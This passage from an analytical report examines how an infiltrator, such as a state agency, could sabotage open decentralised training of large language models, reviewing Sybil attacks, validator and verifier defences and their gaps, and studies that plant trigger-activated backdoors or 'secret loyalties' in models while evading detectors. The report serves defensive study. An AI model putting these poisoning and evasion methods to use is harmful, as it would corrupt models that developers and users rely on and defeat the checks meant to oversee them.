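An attacker can still return after every ban if it serves the probation again. The researchers suggest making probation long enough for the model to recover and make some progress between attacks. In their tests with almost half of the peers malicious, a probation lasting a tenth of the total training time was more than three times as long as the slowest recovery. When about a fifth of the peers were malicious, a hundredth of the training time was enough. They call this rule a heuristic and offer no rigorous guarantee. The rule also fails if the attacker controls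 half of the computing power, or slightly less, because malicious validators can approve each other without doing the work. An agency could afford that much computing power in any open run so far.

The method would also take more computing time in a run like Covenant-72B, where a validator would need about 20 minutes to repeat a single update. The hashes also match only if the repeated calculation gives the same result down to the last digit, and results often differ slightly between chips and software.

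### Ten Sybils against ten hospitals

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested what happens as Sybil identities approach and pass a majority. They divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to identify patients who had died in hospital. The hospitals used *federated learning*, in which participants keep their own data and share only updates. From the tenth of fifty rounds, Sybils joined and trained on real records with deaths and survivals swapped.

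The table gives the probability that the finished model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the model tends to assign the higher risk to the survivor.

| Defence | 5 Sybils, 10 hospitals | 10 Sybils, 10 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, weighted by data | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Limit on update size | 0.737 | 0.202 |
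| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Identity check | 0.872 | 0.873 |

With five Sybils, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all withstood the attack. With ten, they produced models that were worse than guessing, even though the researchers had set these rules for the actual number of Sybils, as far as each rule allowed. Krum's score of 0.113 means its model had learned the reversed outcomes almost as well as an honestly trained model learns the real ones.

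Under the 1 − 2f formula, training would stall when f is exactly one half, and limiting the size of updates should have brought the result close to that. Instead, training moved the model backwards. Training on reversed outcomes does not produce the exact opposite of an honest update, and the Sybils probably agreed with each other more than the hospitals did. The formula is a useful guide when the two sides are evenly matched, but an attacker with a coherent aim can do more than cancel out the honest peers.

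FoolsGold, like the later SybilWall defence, gives less weight to peers whose updates are too similar. That worked well here because all the Sybils pursued the same goal in the same way, but an attacker who knows which defence is running can choose an attack that beats it. In another test, the Sybils all sent the same random update, each with its own noise added. Even with only five Sybils, their updates were less alike than the hospitals' updates, and FoolsGold gradually shifted all the weight to the Sybils. The score fell to 0.464, whereas Krum still scored 0.897 against ten such Sybils.

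The identity check admitted only hospitals that a trusted authority had approved. It rejected every Sybil submission but could not stop an approved hospital from cheating. When the two largest hospitals reversed their own outcomes, the check's mean score over three trials was 0.411 with a plain average and 0.893 with a median. A government could get into a whitelisted training run by recruiting a member. One or two such insiders can ruin a plain average, but a robust rule can contain them because they remain a minority.

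### From small models to large runs

The mathematical limits do not depend on the size of a model. One unrestricted peer can control a plain average of updates to a 72-billion-parameter model as easily as an average of ten numbers. If a run is evenly split between honest and malicious peers, no rule based only on their updates can identify the honest side.

The exact accuracy losses measured in these experiments are unlikely to recur in a large language model, because the models tested were much smaller. The hospital model had 4,225 parameters, and the image model that small shifts damaged so badly had about a million. Even ALBERT-large is about 4,000 times smaller than Covenant-72B. The general pattern in the hospital result is still likely to carry over, since theory predicts that robust averaging rules fail when half the updates are corrupted.

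Each peer in a large run trains on far more data before it reports, which should help the defenders by reducing random differences between updates and leaving less room to hide small malicious shifts. Two other features favour the attacker. Peers that train alone for 30 steps drift apart, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes poorer aggregation as a drawback of exchanging updates less often. These runs also commonly apply momentum to the shared model, which can carry part of a corrupt update into later rounds. Most experiments on robust rules exchanged gradients after every step, so they did not test either effect.

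Newer research on large language models often involves training less than the full model. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026), for example, participants start from a finished model, leave its original parameters unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. This setup resembles an open project that adapts a published model, but the results are weak evidence about an attack on a model that strangers are training from scratch.

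## How open training networks check what their members send

No averaging rule can protect a run once half of the updates are corrupt, so open networks also test whether each update improves the model, or repeat some of the peers' work. Both checks take computing power, and the network has to trust whoever runs them.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

Gauntlet is the scoring system behind Covenant-72B. Its validator applies one peer's update to its own copy of the model and measures whether the model gets better at predicting text. Lidin and colleagues describe the calculation as they used it in the earlier 1.2-billion-parameter run.

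The calculation starts from the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a given text. The validator picks a random sample of text, D, and compares the loss before and after the trial:

loss score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here L is the loss, θ is the current parameters, Δ is the peer's update and β is the size of the trial step. The validator sets β smaller than the run's real step because one peer's update is noisier than an average of many, and a big trial step can make a good update look harmful.

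Suppose the loss is 2.500 before the trial and 2.496 after it. The score is 0.004, so the update helped. If a saboteur sent the exact opposite of that update, the loss would rise to about 2.504 and the score would be about −0.004.

The validator then repeats the trial on the peer's assigned text, where an honest update should help more. In the example, the loss on the assigned text might fall from 2.510 to 2.504, a score of 0.006. That is higher than 0.004, so the validator records a mark of +1. If it had been lower, the mark would have been −1. The validator keeps a running average of these marks, μ:

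new μ = γ × old μ + (1 − γ) × latest mark

The setting γ, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the average changes. An honest peer's μ should rise above zero. A copied update comes from training on someone else's text, so it has no special effect on the copier's own text. The copier therefore gets +1 about as often as −1, and its μ stays near zero.

Loss scores vary a lot from round to round, even for a peer that does the same thing every time. The order of the peers within a round was more reliable, and those that had processed more text usually ranked higher. So the validator treats each round as a match between the five peers it samples, and uses OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer contests, to turn the results into a long-run rating. A peer's overall score is its rating multiplied by μ, so a copier scores near zero even if its rating is excellent.

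These trials are slow, so the validator also runs quick checks on many more peers, always including the ones currently at the top. It checks that each peer uploaded its update on time and in the right format. Each peer also sends two numbers from every block of its parameters, and the validator uses them to estimate how many steps the peer's copy of the model has drifted from the correct one. More than three steps counts as a failure. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five in a row cut it to about 24% of its earlier value.

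Finally, the software scaled the updates of the 15 highest-scoring peers to the same length and averaged them. In Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues scaled each update relative to the median length.

This scoring rules out the crudest sabotage, because a peer that sends reversed updates gets negative scores and is soon dropped from the average. To stay in the average, an infiltrator has to send updates that improve the model more than those of the peers just below the cutoff.

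### What Gauntlet can miss

Lidin and colleagues admit that a peer may still misbehave in a way the score does not detect, or do harm before its score falls.

The loss score measures average performance on a random sample of text. An update can improve that average and still change how the model handles a rare subject that the sample doesn't cover. The score is therefore much better at detecting plain sabotage, which makes the model predict text poorly, than at detecting planted behaviours.

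The time it takes to downgrade a malicious peer is easier to estimate. Suppose 25 peers are active and the validator tests five of them at random in each round. A peer that turns malicious gets through an average of four rounds before its first test. If seven Sybil identities with places in Covenant-72B had reversed their updates together, training would have progressed at 30% of its normal speed, so four rounds of this would have delayed the run by about an hour. The real delay could be several times longer, because one bad result lowers a peer's long-run rating only part of the way to a downgrade. But once downgraded, the infiltrator would lose the places it had paid to earn, so this is a poor way to delay a run that lasts months.

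Lidin and colleagues give a more drastic example, in which a single update of enormous magnitude could disrupt the average even if it got in only once. They therefore chose to scale all updates to the same magnitude, after deciding that the more sophisticated published defences were too slow or held back training. They write that this greatly reduced the influence of Byzantine peers in practice, but give no figures.

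The researchers' remaining evidence comes from a live run and simulations. The live run lasted 20,000 rounds and produced a model about as good as one they trained conventionally for comparison. In the simulations, one peer processed the normal 400,000 tokens a round, another processed 800,000, and a third paused for three rounds and then continued with an outdated model. Gauntlet's ratings soon separated the three, but none of them was trying to do damage. The live run exposed Gauntlet to strangers who may have wanted to earn token rewards without doing the work, and Covenant-72B did the same at a much larger scale. This is decent evidence that Gauntlet can tell good work from lazy work, but much weaker evidence that it could handle a state willing to lose money, behave well for weeks and study the scoring code before attacking.

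Gauntlet also can't prove that anyone cheated. It lets peers change how they train because its designers want them to compete and find improvements. In the first half of the live run, the model learned faster than the conventionally trained one, perhaps because some peers were processing extra text. But this freedom also means that a bad update may come from a failed experiment as easily as from a saboteur.

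All of these checks depend on the validator. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on the 72-billion-parameter run, says that a validator became unstable, partly because it ran out of memory, and that this could put peers out of step with the shared model. A state could therefore also target the leading validator, or the company that stores the updates.

### Why pipeline runs need other checks

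In a data-parallel run, the validator can test each peer's update to the whole model. In a pipeline, machines pass intermediate results, called *activations*, forward and gradients backward. False activations or gradients can corrupt other machines' work before anyone has an update to score.

Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) explain in *Position* that comparing machines with one another doesn't work well here either. Many organisers have the resources for only one pipeline, so no two machines do the same job. Even with several pipelines, activations from honest machines differ widely because they depend on the text being processed. A machine that receives a false result can't detect it and uses it in its own computation.

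The researchers tested this by further training existing language models on a pipeline of six machines, one of them malicious. The malicious machine either reversed the signs of its activations or replaced its gradients with random noise. They measured the damage by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. At an attack rate of 70%, either attack raised a 350-million-parameter model's perplexity on web text from 41 to more than 3,500.

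At an attack rate of 30%, some attacked models did better than the clean ones. The researchers suggest that the clean models had trained for too long and begun to memorise their data. If so, the clean models are a poor baseline, but the damage at the higher attack rate is far too large to be explained by a poor baseline.

### SENTINEL

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, propose a check for pipelines that doesn't repeat anyone's work. They work at Pluralis Research. The organisers put trusted machines, called verifiers, between the stages of the pipeline, and all messages from one stage to the next go through them. Several workers serve each stage, and the verifier keeps a running average of what they send:

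new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × mean of the latest messages

In the experiments, β was 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients. The verifier compares every new message with the average on four measures, including the share of numbers with the opposite sign. It flags a worker whose message exceeds the limit on any measure, and it sets those limits from how much acceptable messages have varied recently. It bans a worker after five flags, though a worker can lose a flag by behaving well for 100 steps. It bans a worker immediately for a message 100 times over the limit.

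One false activation distorts everything calculated from it, so honest workers further along would also appear to be cheating. When a verifier flags a worker, it therefore signals later verifiers to disregard that batch of text. During the backward pass, the verifiers replace the affected gradients with their stored average. The other workers continue as usual, and the attacker gets no sign of being detected.

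#### What the tests found

The main experiments trained a 600-million-parameter model for 5,000 steps on 128 workers, arranged in 16 stages of eight. Two workers in each stage were malicious, and only a quarter of the malicious workers attacked at a time. The researchers report an F1 score, which combines the share of attackers they caught with the share of bans that were correct, so a score of 100 means they caught every attacker and banned nobody else.

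| Attack | F1 score | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.819 | 3.821 |
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100 | 3.809 | 11.761 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 94.1 | 3.841 | 7.675 |
| Activations with disguised noise | 100 | 3.826 | 7.682 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100 | 3.826 | 10.157 |
| Gradients with disguised noise | 88.4 | 3.943 | 4.176 |
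| Gradients reversed | 0 | 3.893 | 3.893 |
| 1% of gradient signs flipped | 0 | 3.990 | 3.982 |

SENTINEL stopped every attack that would have wrecked the model, most of them within about 15 steps. It detected none of the reversed gradients or flipped signs, probably because honest gradients scatter around zero, so a reversed one is about as far from the average as a normal one.

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected attacks do little harm, and they prove under simplified conditions that the harm is at most proportional to the detection limit. This is a fair defence against an attacker who wants to stop the run, but the worst of the undetected attacks raised the loss by 0.17, or about 19% higher perplexity. That might be enough for a government that wanted to make the model slightly worse without being noticed. The test ran for only 5,000 steps, so the gap might close or widen in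 a longer run.

The running average was essential. When the researchers compared each message only with others from the same step, more than three quarters of the bans hit honest workers, and the loss ended at 6.25. They also tested attackers who knew how SENTINEL worked, kept a similar running average and drifted slowly away from it. SENTINEL caught them all. This is encouraging, but it is only one strategy, and the researchers designed it themselves.

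Results were less consistent in larger tests:

- With 256 workers, six of the 16 at each stage malicious, SENTINEL caught only about a quarter of the attackers who added random noise to their activations.
- With a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 64 workers, it caught none of the attackers who did this. It caught all those who sent old activations, but most of its bans in that test hit honest workers.
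- With a model of about 4 billion parameters on 176 workers, and a mixture of attacks on activations, 95% of bans were correct but three in ten attackers escaped, for an F1 score of 79.6.

The final loss of the 4-billion-parameter model was still only 0.05 worse than without an attack. The researchers also trained the smaller model on 128 rented cloud machines in different locations, using software that routes work to whichever machine is free. Three in eight workers were malicious at most stages. Training continued normally with SENTINEL but broke down without it.

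#### What SENTINEL assumes

SENTINEL works only if several conditions hold:

- The organisers control the verifiers.
- The first and last stages are honest, because they handle the training text and calculate the loss.
- Only honest workers take part in a warm-up period, which lasted 1,000 steps in the main tests.
- Fewer than half of the workers at every stage are malicious.
- The attackers don't coordinate too closely. In one test, SENTINEL coped when up to 60% of them attacked together, but beyond that it began to flag many honest workers.

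Organisers can meet the first three by paying for some machines themselves. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest running one complete pipeline in-house, training on it alone at first and then inviting the public to add more. In their example of 40 stages with eight workers each, the organisers would supply one worker in eight. The researchers estimate that renting a verifier for a 4-billion-parameter model costs about 15 cents an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker.

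An honest majority at every stage is much harder to guarantee. In most of the tests, the researchers placed the same number of attackers at each stage. A real network might assign newcomers at random, which would put more attackers at some stages than at others. If a quarter of 128 workers were malicious and the workers were assigned randomly to 16 stages of eight, the chance that at least one stage had four or more attackers would be about 91%. The researchers give a formula for how many attackers a randomly assigned network can safely tolerate, but it guarantees nothing with only eight workers per stage. Under the formula, a network with 100 workers at each of 16 stages could have about a third of them malicious and still have a 95% chance of keeping an honest majority at every stage.

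An infiltrator therefore needs fewer machines to defeat SENTINEL at some stage of the pipeline than to outvote the honest peers in a data-parallel run. It can't choose its stage if the organisers assign stages, as Pluralis does, but with enough machines it may not need to.

Pluralis also tries to keep bad machines from joining. The Authorizer that Avraham and colleagues describe is meant to admit only unmodified copies of the official software. This would block every attack in the table above if it always worked, but a machine's owner controls everything the machine reports about itself, and an intelligence agency probably has people who are good at making altered software look genuine.

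### Repeating the work

The most direct way to check a calculation is to repeat it. Lu and colleagues built this into the pipeline by giving each stage a second copy of the previous stage's layers. Each stage receives the previous stage's input and output, repeats the calculation and checks that the results match. Because the previous stage could misreport its input, the checking stage also gets that input directly from the machine that produced it.

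An alarm alone does not identify the culprit, because the alarm may be false. Lu and colleagues therefore route all messages through a trusted central server, which narrows the suspects to two adjacent stages. The server then skips both for that step and sends the data to the stage after them, so training can continue.

They state that this detects every attack, but they argued this logically and did not test it. The argument also assumes that only one stage is malicious. An attacker could use Sybil identities to control two neighbouring stages. The second stage could then avoid reporting the first, and the stage after them would find nothing wrong with the second stage's work.

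The defence did keep the models usable in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Under attack, a 7-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 3,077 without the defence and 53 with it. Its perplexity with no attack was 103, which is worse than the defended result. Lu and colleagues think this is because skipping layers happened to reduce memorisation.

Duplicating work to check it uses half of the computing. Dolatabadi and colleagues compare 6,483 tokens a second under duplicated work with 12,966 under SENTINEL. The second figure is exactly twice the first, so they probably calculated the comparison rather than measured it, but the factor of two is reasonable.

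#### Verde

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, apply the same idea to whole training jobs. Most of them work at Gensyn, a company that builds tools for decentralised machine learning. A client gives the same job to two or more strangers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee finds out who is wrong without repeating the job:

1. Each trainer has saved copies of the model at intervals and sends the referee their hashes. The referee finds the first one that differs.
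2. The trainers redo that stretch and save copies more often, until the referee has narrowed the dispute to one training step.
3. They then compare hashes for every operation within that step, such as a single multiplication of two tables of numbers, and the referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
4. The referee performs that one operation and sees which trainer got it wrong.

The referee needs about 1% of the computing resources required to run the model. With 20 saved copies at each level, the trainers repeat less than 6% of the job.

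As with Gorbunov and colleagues' audits, the hashes match only if honest machines get identical results, which they normally don't. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add numbers in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that forces every chip to use the same order. On Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip, this made training a 1-billion-parameter model take 67% longer and fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model take 126% longer. With two trainers doing every job, training takes about 3.3 times the ordinary amount of computing and fine-tuning about 4.5 times.

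That still takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof, in which one machine proves mathematically that it did the work correctly. Arun and colleagues estimate that such proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original calculation. A proof for one training step of a 125-million-parameter model took about 15 minutes.

Verde guarantees the right answer if at least one of the trainers assigned to a job is honest. An infiltrator can defeat it by controlling all of them. If the network picks two of twenty peers at random and seven are Sybil identities, the chance that both belong to the infiltrator is about 11%. With ten Sybils it is about 24%. Adding a third trainer would cut the 11% to about 3%, but the network would then have to run every job three times. Arun and colleagues recognise the problem and say a practical system needs many trainers who are unlikely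 to collude.

Verde could not have checked Covenant-72B because RepOps worked on one chip at a time and only with 32-bit numbers, while each Covenant-72B peer used at least eight chips. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* reports that the company has deployed Verde in Judge, a product that evaluates AI models for a prediction market, but evaluating a finished model is a much smaller job than training one.

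### Checking text instead of updates

Some open projects avoid the problem by never letting strangers train the model. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes answers to problems, software scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Writing the answers takes most of the computing, and organisers can give this part to outsiders. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect did this with its 32-billion-parameter model. Strangers generated the answers, while the company's own machines trained the model and distributed each new version.

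A dishonest contributor might save money by using a smaller model, or try to influence the training by submitting text of its own choosing. Prime Intellect's main check is TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). After every 32 tokens, the contributor's software takes the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer and packs them into a 258-byte record. A validator runs the submitted text through the correct model and compares the resulting numbers with the record. TOPLOC uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them least, and it allows small differences, so the two machines don't need identical chips.

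The check is fast because a model can read a finished text all at once but has to write one token at a time. Checking a text can take as little as a hundredth of the time it took to write, and keeping the records slowed contributors by about 1%. In Ong and colleagues' tests, TOPLOC made no mistakes in detecting changes to the model, numerical precision or prompt, even when the prompt change was a short instruction to praise tacos.

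However, TOPLOC shows only that the right model processed the text, not that it generated the text. A contributor could produce the answer with a small model, run it through the large one and submit a valid record. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that slight changes to a prompt or a model are also much harder to detect.

INTELLECT-2 used several other checks to narrow the gap. The validator checked how probable the large model found each token, because text from another source contains too many improbable ones. It also checked that answers had not stopped early, and it assigned problems by a fixed formula so that contributors could not pick easy ones. Contributors themselves ran the code that scored answers to programming problems. Jaghouar and colleagues mention only one check on the scores contributors reported, which was that the values fell within set bounds, so a false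 but plausible score might have got through.

*Hail to the Thief* (2025) presents what it describes as the first attacks on this kind of shared training. In these attacks, malicious members only submit specially written answers. The paper's two defences stopped up to 100% of the attacks, except for one that wasted the network's time with very long answers. Honest answers can be long too, so the only remedy was to set a maximum length for each task.

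### What each check costs and whom it trusts

| Check | What it catches | What it costs | Whom it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet | Updates that don't improve predictions on sampled text, copied updates, peers out of step | Trial runs of the model for a sample of peers each round | The validator |
| SENTINEL | Messages between stages that differ clearly from the recent average | Cheap extra machines, but no repeated training | The verifiers, the first and last stages, the warm-up workers and a majority at every stage |
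| Duplicated layers (Lu and colleagues) | Any false result from a single malicious stage | About half the network's speed | A central server, the first and last stages, and the malicious stage's neighbours |
| Verde | Any departure from the prescribed calculation | About 3.3 to 4.5 times the computing in two tests | The referee and at least one of the machines doing the job |
| TOPLOC | Text processed with the wrong model, prompt or precision | About 1% slower writing, plus a quick check | The validator and, in INTELLECT-2, the machines that train and distribute the model |

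Gauntlet and TOPLOC are the only checks that have been used to protect large open runs. An agency that wanted to sabotage a run like Covenant-72B would mainly have to get past Gauntlet, and could probably do so only by sending updates good enough to help the model. A pipeline run looks more vulnerable, because the less compute-intensive check misses some harmful gradients and the thorough one halves training speed.

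Every method in the table also relies on some machines that the organisers control or have good reason to trust. If volunteers did the checking too, a government would have no central checker to seize or put under legal pressure, but its infiltrators could become checkers.

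## Which damage lasts: delay, a worse model or a planted behaviour

Organisers who discover that a bad update got past their checks can ban the sender, return to an earlier checkpoint and resume training. Whether the infiltrator has gained anything by then depends on its aim, which could be to stop the run, delay it, weaken the finished model or plant a behaviour that serves its own purposes.

| Effect | Would the organisers notice? | Could they undo it? | Would it deny them the model? |
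|---|---|---|---|
| Stoppage | At once | Usually within hours | Only while it lasts |
| Delay | Yes, if it comes from repeated visible damage | They can extend the run but not recover the time | Only if they need the model by a certain date |
| Weaker model | Perhaps not, if the loss of quality is small | Partly, with more training | Only if the model becomes too poor to use |
| Planted behaviour | Probably not, unless they know what to look for | Partly, and only if they know about it | Generally not, because the model still works |

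Banerjee and Aarne (2026) draw the same distinction between sabotage and subversion in *AI Integrity*, which advises the American government on protecting leading AI systems. They consider sabotage fairly easy to detect, because performance monitoring and benchmark tests reveal it. Testers can also find a general political bias by asking the model enough questions. But a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a request contains a particular trigger, can stay hidden during testing. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about "secret loyalties", where a capable model schemes for the attacker without any trigger, but they thought the models of the time could not do this.

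Delaying a run is also sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne call attacks that slow development "quite plausible" but leave them out of their analysis. These attacks matter a great deal to a government interested in denial, and their effect is fairly easy to estimate.

### Stopping a run

An infiltrator that holds many places can try to stop a run by leaving all of them at once. INTELLECT-1 gives some idea of the effect. It grew from 4 to 14 participants over 42 days and handled gradual arrivals and departures well. But according to the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024), suddenly losing 4 of 12 participants affected the stability of training, and the team went back to a checkpoint. To remove about the same share of Covenant-72B's participants, an infiltrator would have needed seven of its twenty places.

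The INTELLECT-1 team still finished its model. Covenant-72B was better prepared for departures because it kept spare peers active. A pipeline run loses a slice of the model if every machine holding that slice leaves, but *All is Not Lost* (2025) describes a way to rebuild the slice in about 30 seconds without a checkpoint, although the model then needs some extra training.

A mass departure also shows the organisers which members belonged together. The infiltrator would use up all its identities to interrupt training for a few hours.

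### How much time each success takes

An infiltrator that stays in the run could damage the model repeatedly. Suppose it succeeds once every T hours, the organisers notice after d hours, and the repair takes r hours. The organisers discard everything they trained after the damage, so each success costs them d + r hours. The share of time they lose is

(d + r) / T

If an attack succeeds every 48 hours, and the organisers need 6 hours to notice it and 2 to repair the damage, they lose 8 of every 48 hours, or one sixth of their training time. The table shows the effect on a run that needs 80 days of useful training.

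| One success every | Noticed after | Repaired in | Time lost | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 24 hours | 2 hours | 54% | 175 days |
| 48 hours | 6 hours | 2 hours | 17% | 96 days |
| 48 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours | 6% | 85 days |
| 7 days | 6 hours | 2 hours | 5% | 84 days |
| 7 days | 1 hour | 2 hours | 2% | 81 days |

This formula simplifies a model of accidental errors in supercomputers from *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013). The original model adds half the time between checkpoints, because the organisers also lose the good work done between the last save and the damage. With a checkpoint every two hours, the loss in the 48-hour example rises from 17% to 19%. The formula is reliable only when the time lost to each error is much shorter than the time between errors. If d + r grows as large as T, the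 run makes no progress.

Aupy and colleagues also found that the best interval between checkpoints hardly depends on how long detection takes. Organisers who are slow to notice damage therefore have to get better at noticing it, because saving more often won't make up for the delay.

Ordinary breakdowns show how much lost time a project can tolerate. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 B200 chips that trained a 102-billion-parameter model. Training stopped about once every 56 hours and lost 0.98 hours of work each time. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when software restarted the job and 3.3 hours when staff did. These figures mix averages and medians, but they imply a loss of roughly 5% to 8%, even though crashes are noticed almost immediately. The paper also cites a study of larger clusters in which slow machines affected 59% of big training jobs and delayed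 their completion by 35% on average. Losing a sixth of the time would annoy the organisers, but data centres already tolerate larger losses.

The infiltrator's own honest work reduces the delay further. Seven reliable newcomers would have shortened Covenant-72B's training from about 81 days to 69. If they then sabotaged the run successfully once every two days, destroying a sixth of its time, training would have taken about 83 days. The infiltrator would have spent between $750,000 and $1.1 million on chip rental to delay the model by two days. With only one success a week, the run would have finished in about 72 days, more than a week earlier than without the infiltrator.

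The infiltrator may succeed less than once a week, because each success gives the organisers a reason to ban the peers involved, and the infiltrator must then earn places for new identities. A probation period like the one Gorbunov and colleagues proposed would directly increase T.

Some damage also disappears without repair. In Gorbunov and colleagues' largest language-model test, one of the two attacks did its worst damage about 20 steps in, and the model recovered after the attackers were banned, without being restored from a checkpoint.

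### When nobody notices

All of this assumes that the organisers eventually notice the damage and still have a clean copy of the model. Aupy and colleagues considered what happens when storage limits how many checkpoints a project can keep. If the damage is older than the oldest saved copy, the project has to start from the beginning. A project that saves every two hours and keeps the last ten copies can go back less than a day.

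Keeping more checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, is an obvious precaution, but they take up a lot of space. Storage use in Lablup's cluster grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mostly because of checkpoints. A volunteer project might struggle to store that much, but it could keep one checkpoint a day and lose at most an extra day of work when it had to return to an earlier one.

The organisers also need to know which saved copy is clean. Aupy and colleagues suggest testing the work just before saving it, so that every tested copy is safe to return to. This works well when the test can detect the damage, but a model with a backdoor could pass a test of text prediction every time.

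Hardware faults provide some evidence about damage that escapes notice. Chips occasionally return a wrong result without any error message, a problem called *silent data corruption*. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites reports that these errors disrupted training of Google's Gemini models every week or two and a 54-day Meta run six times. The usual response is to pause training, find the faulty machine and return to a checkpoint. In the paper's experiments, on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, repeating the latest training step prevented most of the harm from errors that the detector had flagged.

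Problems in training do not always show up in the loss. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) used machines that a data centre had already identified as faulty. During training from scratch, the loss stayed close to normal, but the model's parameters drifted from those of a model trained on a healthy machine. That isn't necessarily harmful, since two models with different parameters can be equally good. When existing models were trained further, most of the faulty machines again produced normal results, but a few runs had sudden jumps in the loss, some of which ruined the model.

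Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, injected errors into two small language models. The errors that caused the largest immediate jumps in the loss tended to fade as training continued, while some that barely showed at first left the largest differences at the end. However, the researchers compared these differences with the variation between undisturbed runs, which was less than 0.0005 in the final loss, so an effect could count as lasting and still be tiny.

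These errors were random, and an attacker could choose more damaging ones. But in an open run, an attacker's work must also pass a validator and still have an effect after being averaged with other participants' work. A faulty chip inside one machine faces neither obstacle. The hardware studies therefore suggest that organisers who watch only the loss will miss some lasting changes, but they don't show that an infiltrator could ruin a large model this way.

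### A slightly weaker model

Banerjee and Aarne are confident that developers would detect sabotage, partly because developers can compare a model with its saved checkpoints. If someone adds random noise to the model's parameters, the comparison shows a jump in the loss. Slow damage produces no jump, so to detect it the organisers would have to know how good the model should have been, and they have no undisturbed copy of the run to compare it with.

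Results from open and whitelisted runs vary so much that a low score is weak evidence of sabotage. Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint of Consilience on MMLU, which has four choices per question, and it scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% and was trained with less than twice as much computation. Differences in training text and methods could easily explain the gap, so no one could tell from the scores alone whether a saboteur had caused part of it.

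Organisers may also repair slow damage without recognising it as sabotage. Late in Covenant-72B's training, the loss and several other measures stopped improving. The team reduced the step size for the shared model from 1 to 0.65, which helped. Nothing suggests that anyone attacked the run, but the team would probably have tried the same remedy if an attack had caused the stall.

It is unclear how much an infiltrator could weaken the model without being caught. Dolatabadi and colleagues charted more than 75 attacks on pipeline training and found that their defence generally caught the more harmful ones more often. An infiltrator therefore has to choose between doing serious damage and staying hidden, although minor damage could add up over several months.

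A small loss of quality usually isn't enough for denial, because the members still get a model and can train it further on whatever they need it for. An exception would be a model only just good enough for the use the government feared, since a small loss might make it useless for that purpose.

### Planting a behaviour

Most of the evidence on planted behaviours comes from *post-training*, the further training of existing models. Post-training suits open networks better than training from scratch does.

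*Hail to the Thief* tested networks whose members learn from one another's written answers. A quarter of the participants were hostile. Most of the models had 1.5 billion parameters. Within 40 rounds, the honest models were repeating a meaningless phrase in almost all their answers. In other tests, they got a simple sum wrong about 90% of the time, added an unwanted code library to just over half of their programs, or wrote answers more than twice as long as before.

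The paper's two defences stopped the phrase and the code library but let through the false sum as well as the long answers. One defence checked whether the model could plausibly have written each word. The other used a second AI model as a judge. With the judge in place, the false sum still spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it. In a separate test, the judge also rejected about a quarter of the good answers, which would waste a lot of honest work.

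A single participant may be enough to plant a behaviour in a model trained in a pipeline. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker one of the middle slices of a 1-billion-parameter model, while the other participants trained the model on financial questions. The finished model answered 94% of dangerous requests when they contained the attacker's trigger, compared with about 20% for a model trained without an attacker. The attack hardly affected the model's performance on financial text, so the other participants had little reason to suspect anything.

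The researchers tested only one defence, another round of safety training at the end, and the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of dangerous requests. They did not test any check on what the machines sent one another. The attacker was also the only participant training its slice. In the Pluralis runs, several machines train each slice and average their work, which would probably dilute the attack.

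In *Ghost in the Cloud*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which a central server combines the updates, again with one hostile participant. They tested one defence that rejected updates that made the model worse at ordinary tasks, and another that checked how each submitted model answered harmful requests. Both worked well against a simple attack, but they detected only 7% of the malicious updates when the attacker used a backdoor designed to evade them. That attack succeeded 80% of the time on three widely used models, without reducing their performance on ordinary tasks.

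A more recent defence did much better. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested a network of 16 participants with no central server, one of whom tried to make the others' models refuse any request containing a trigger word. Without a defence, the worst-affected model belonging to an honest participant refused up to 78% of these requests, compared with 5% when there was no attacker. Refusals stayed close to normal for the first twelve rounds and then rose sharply, so early tests would have been misleading.

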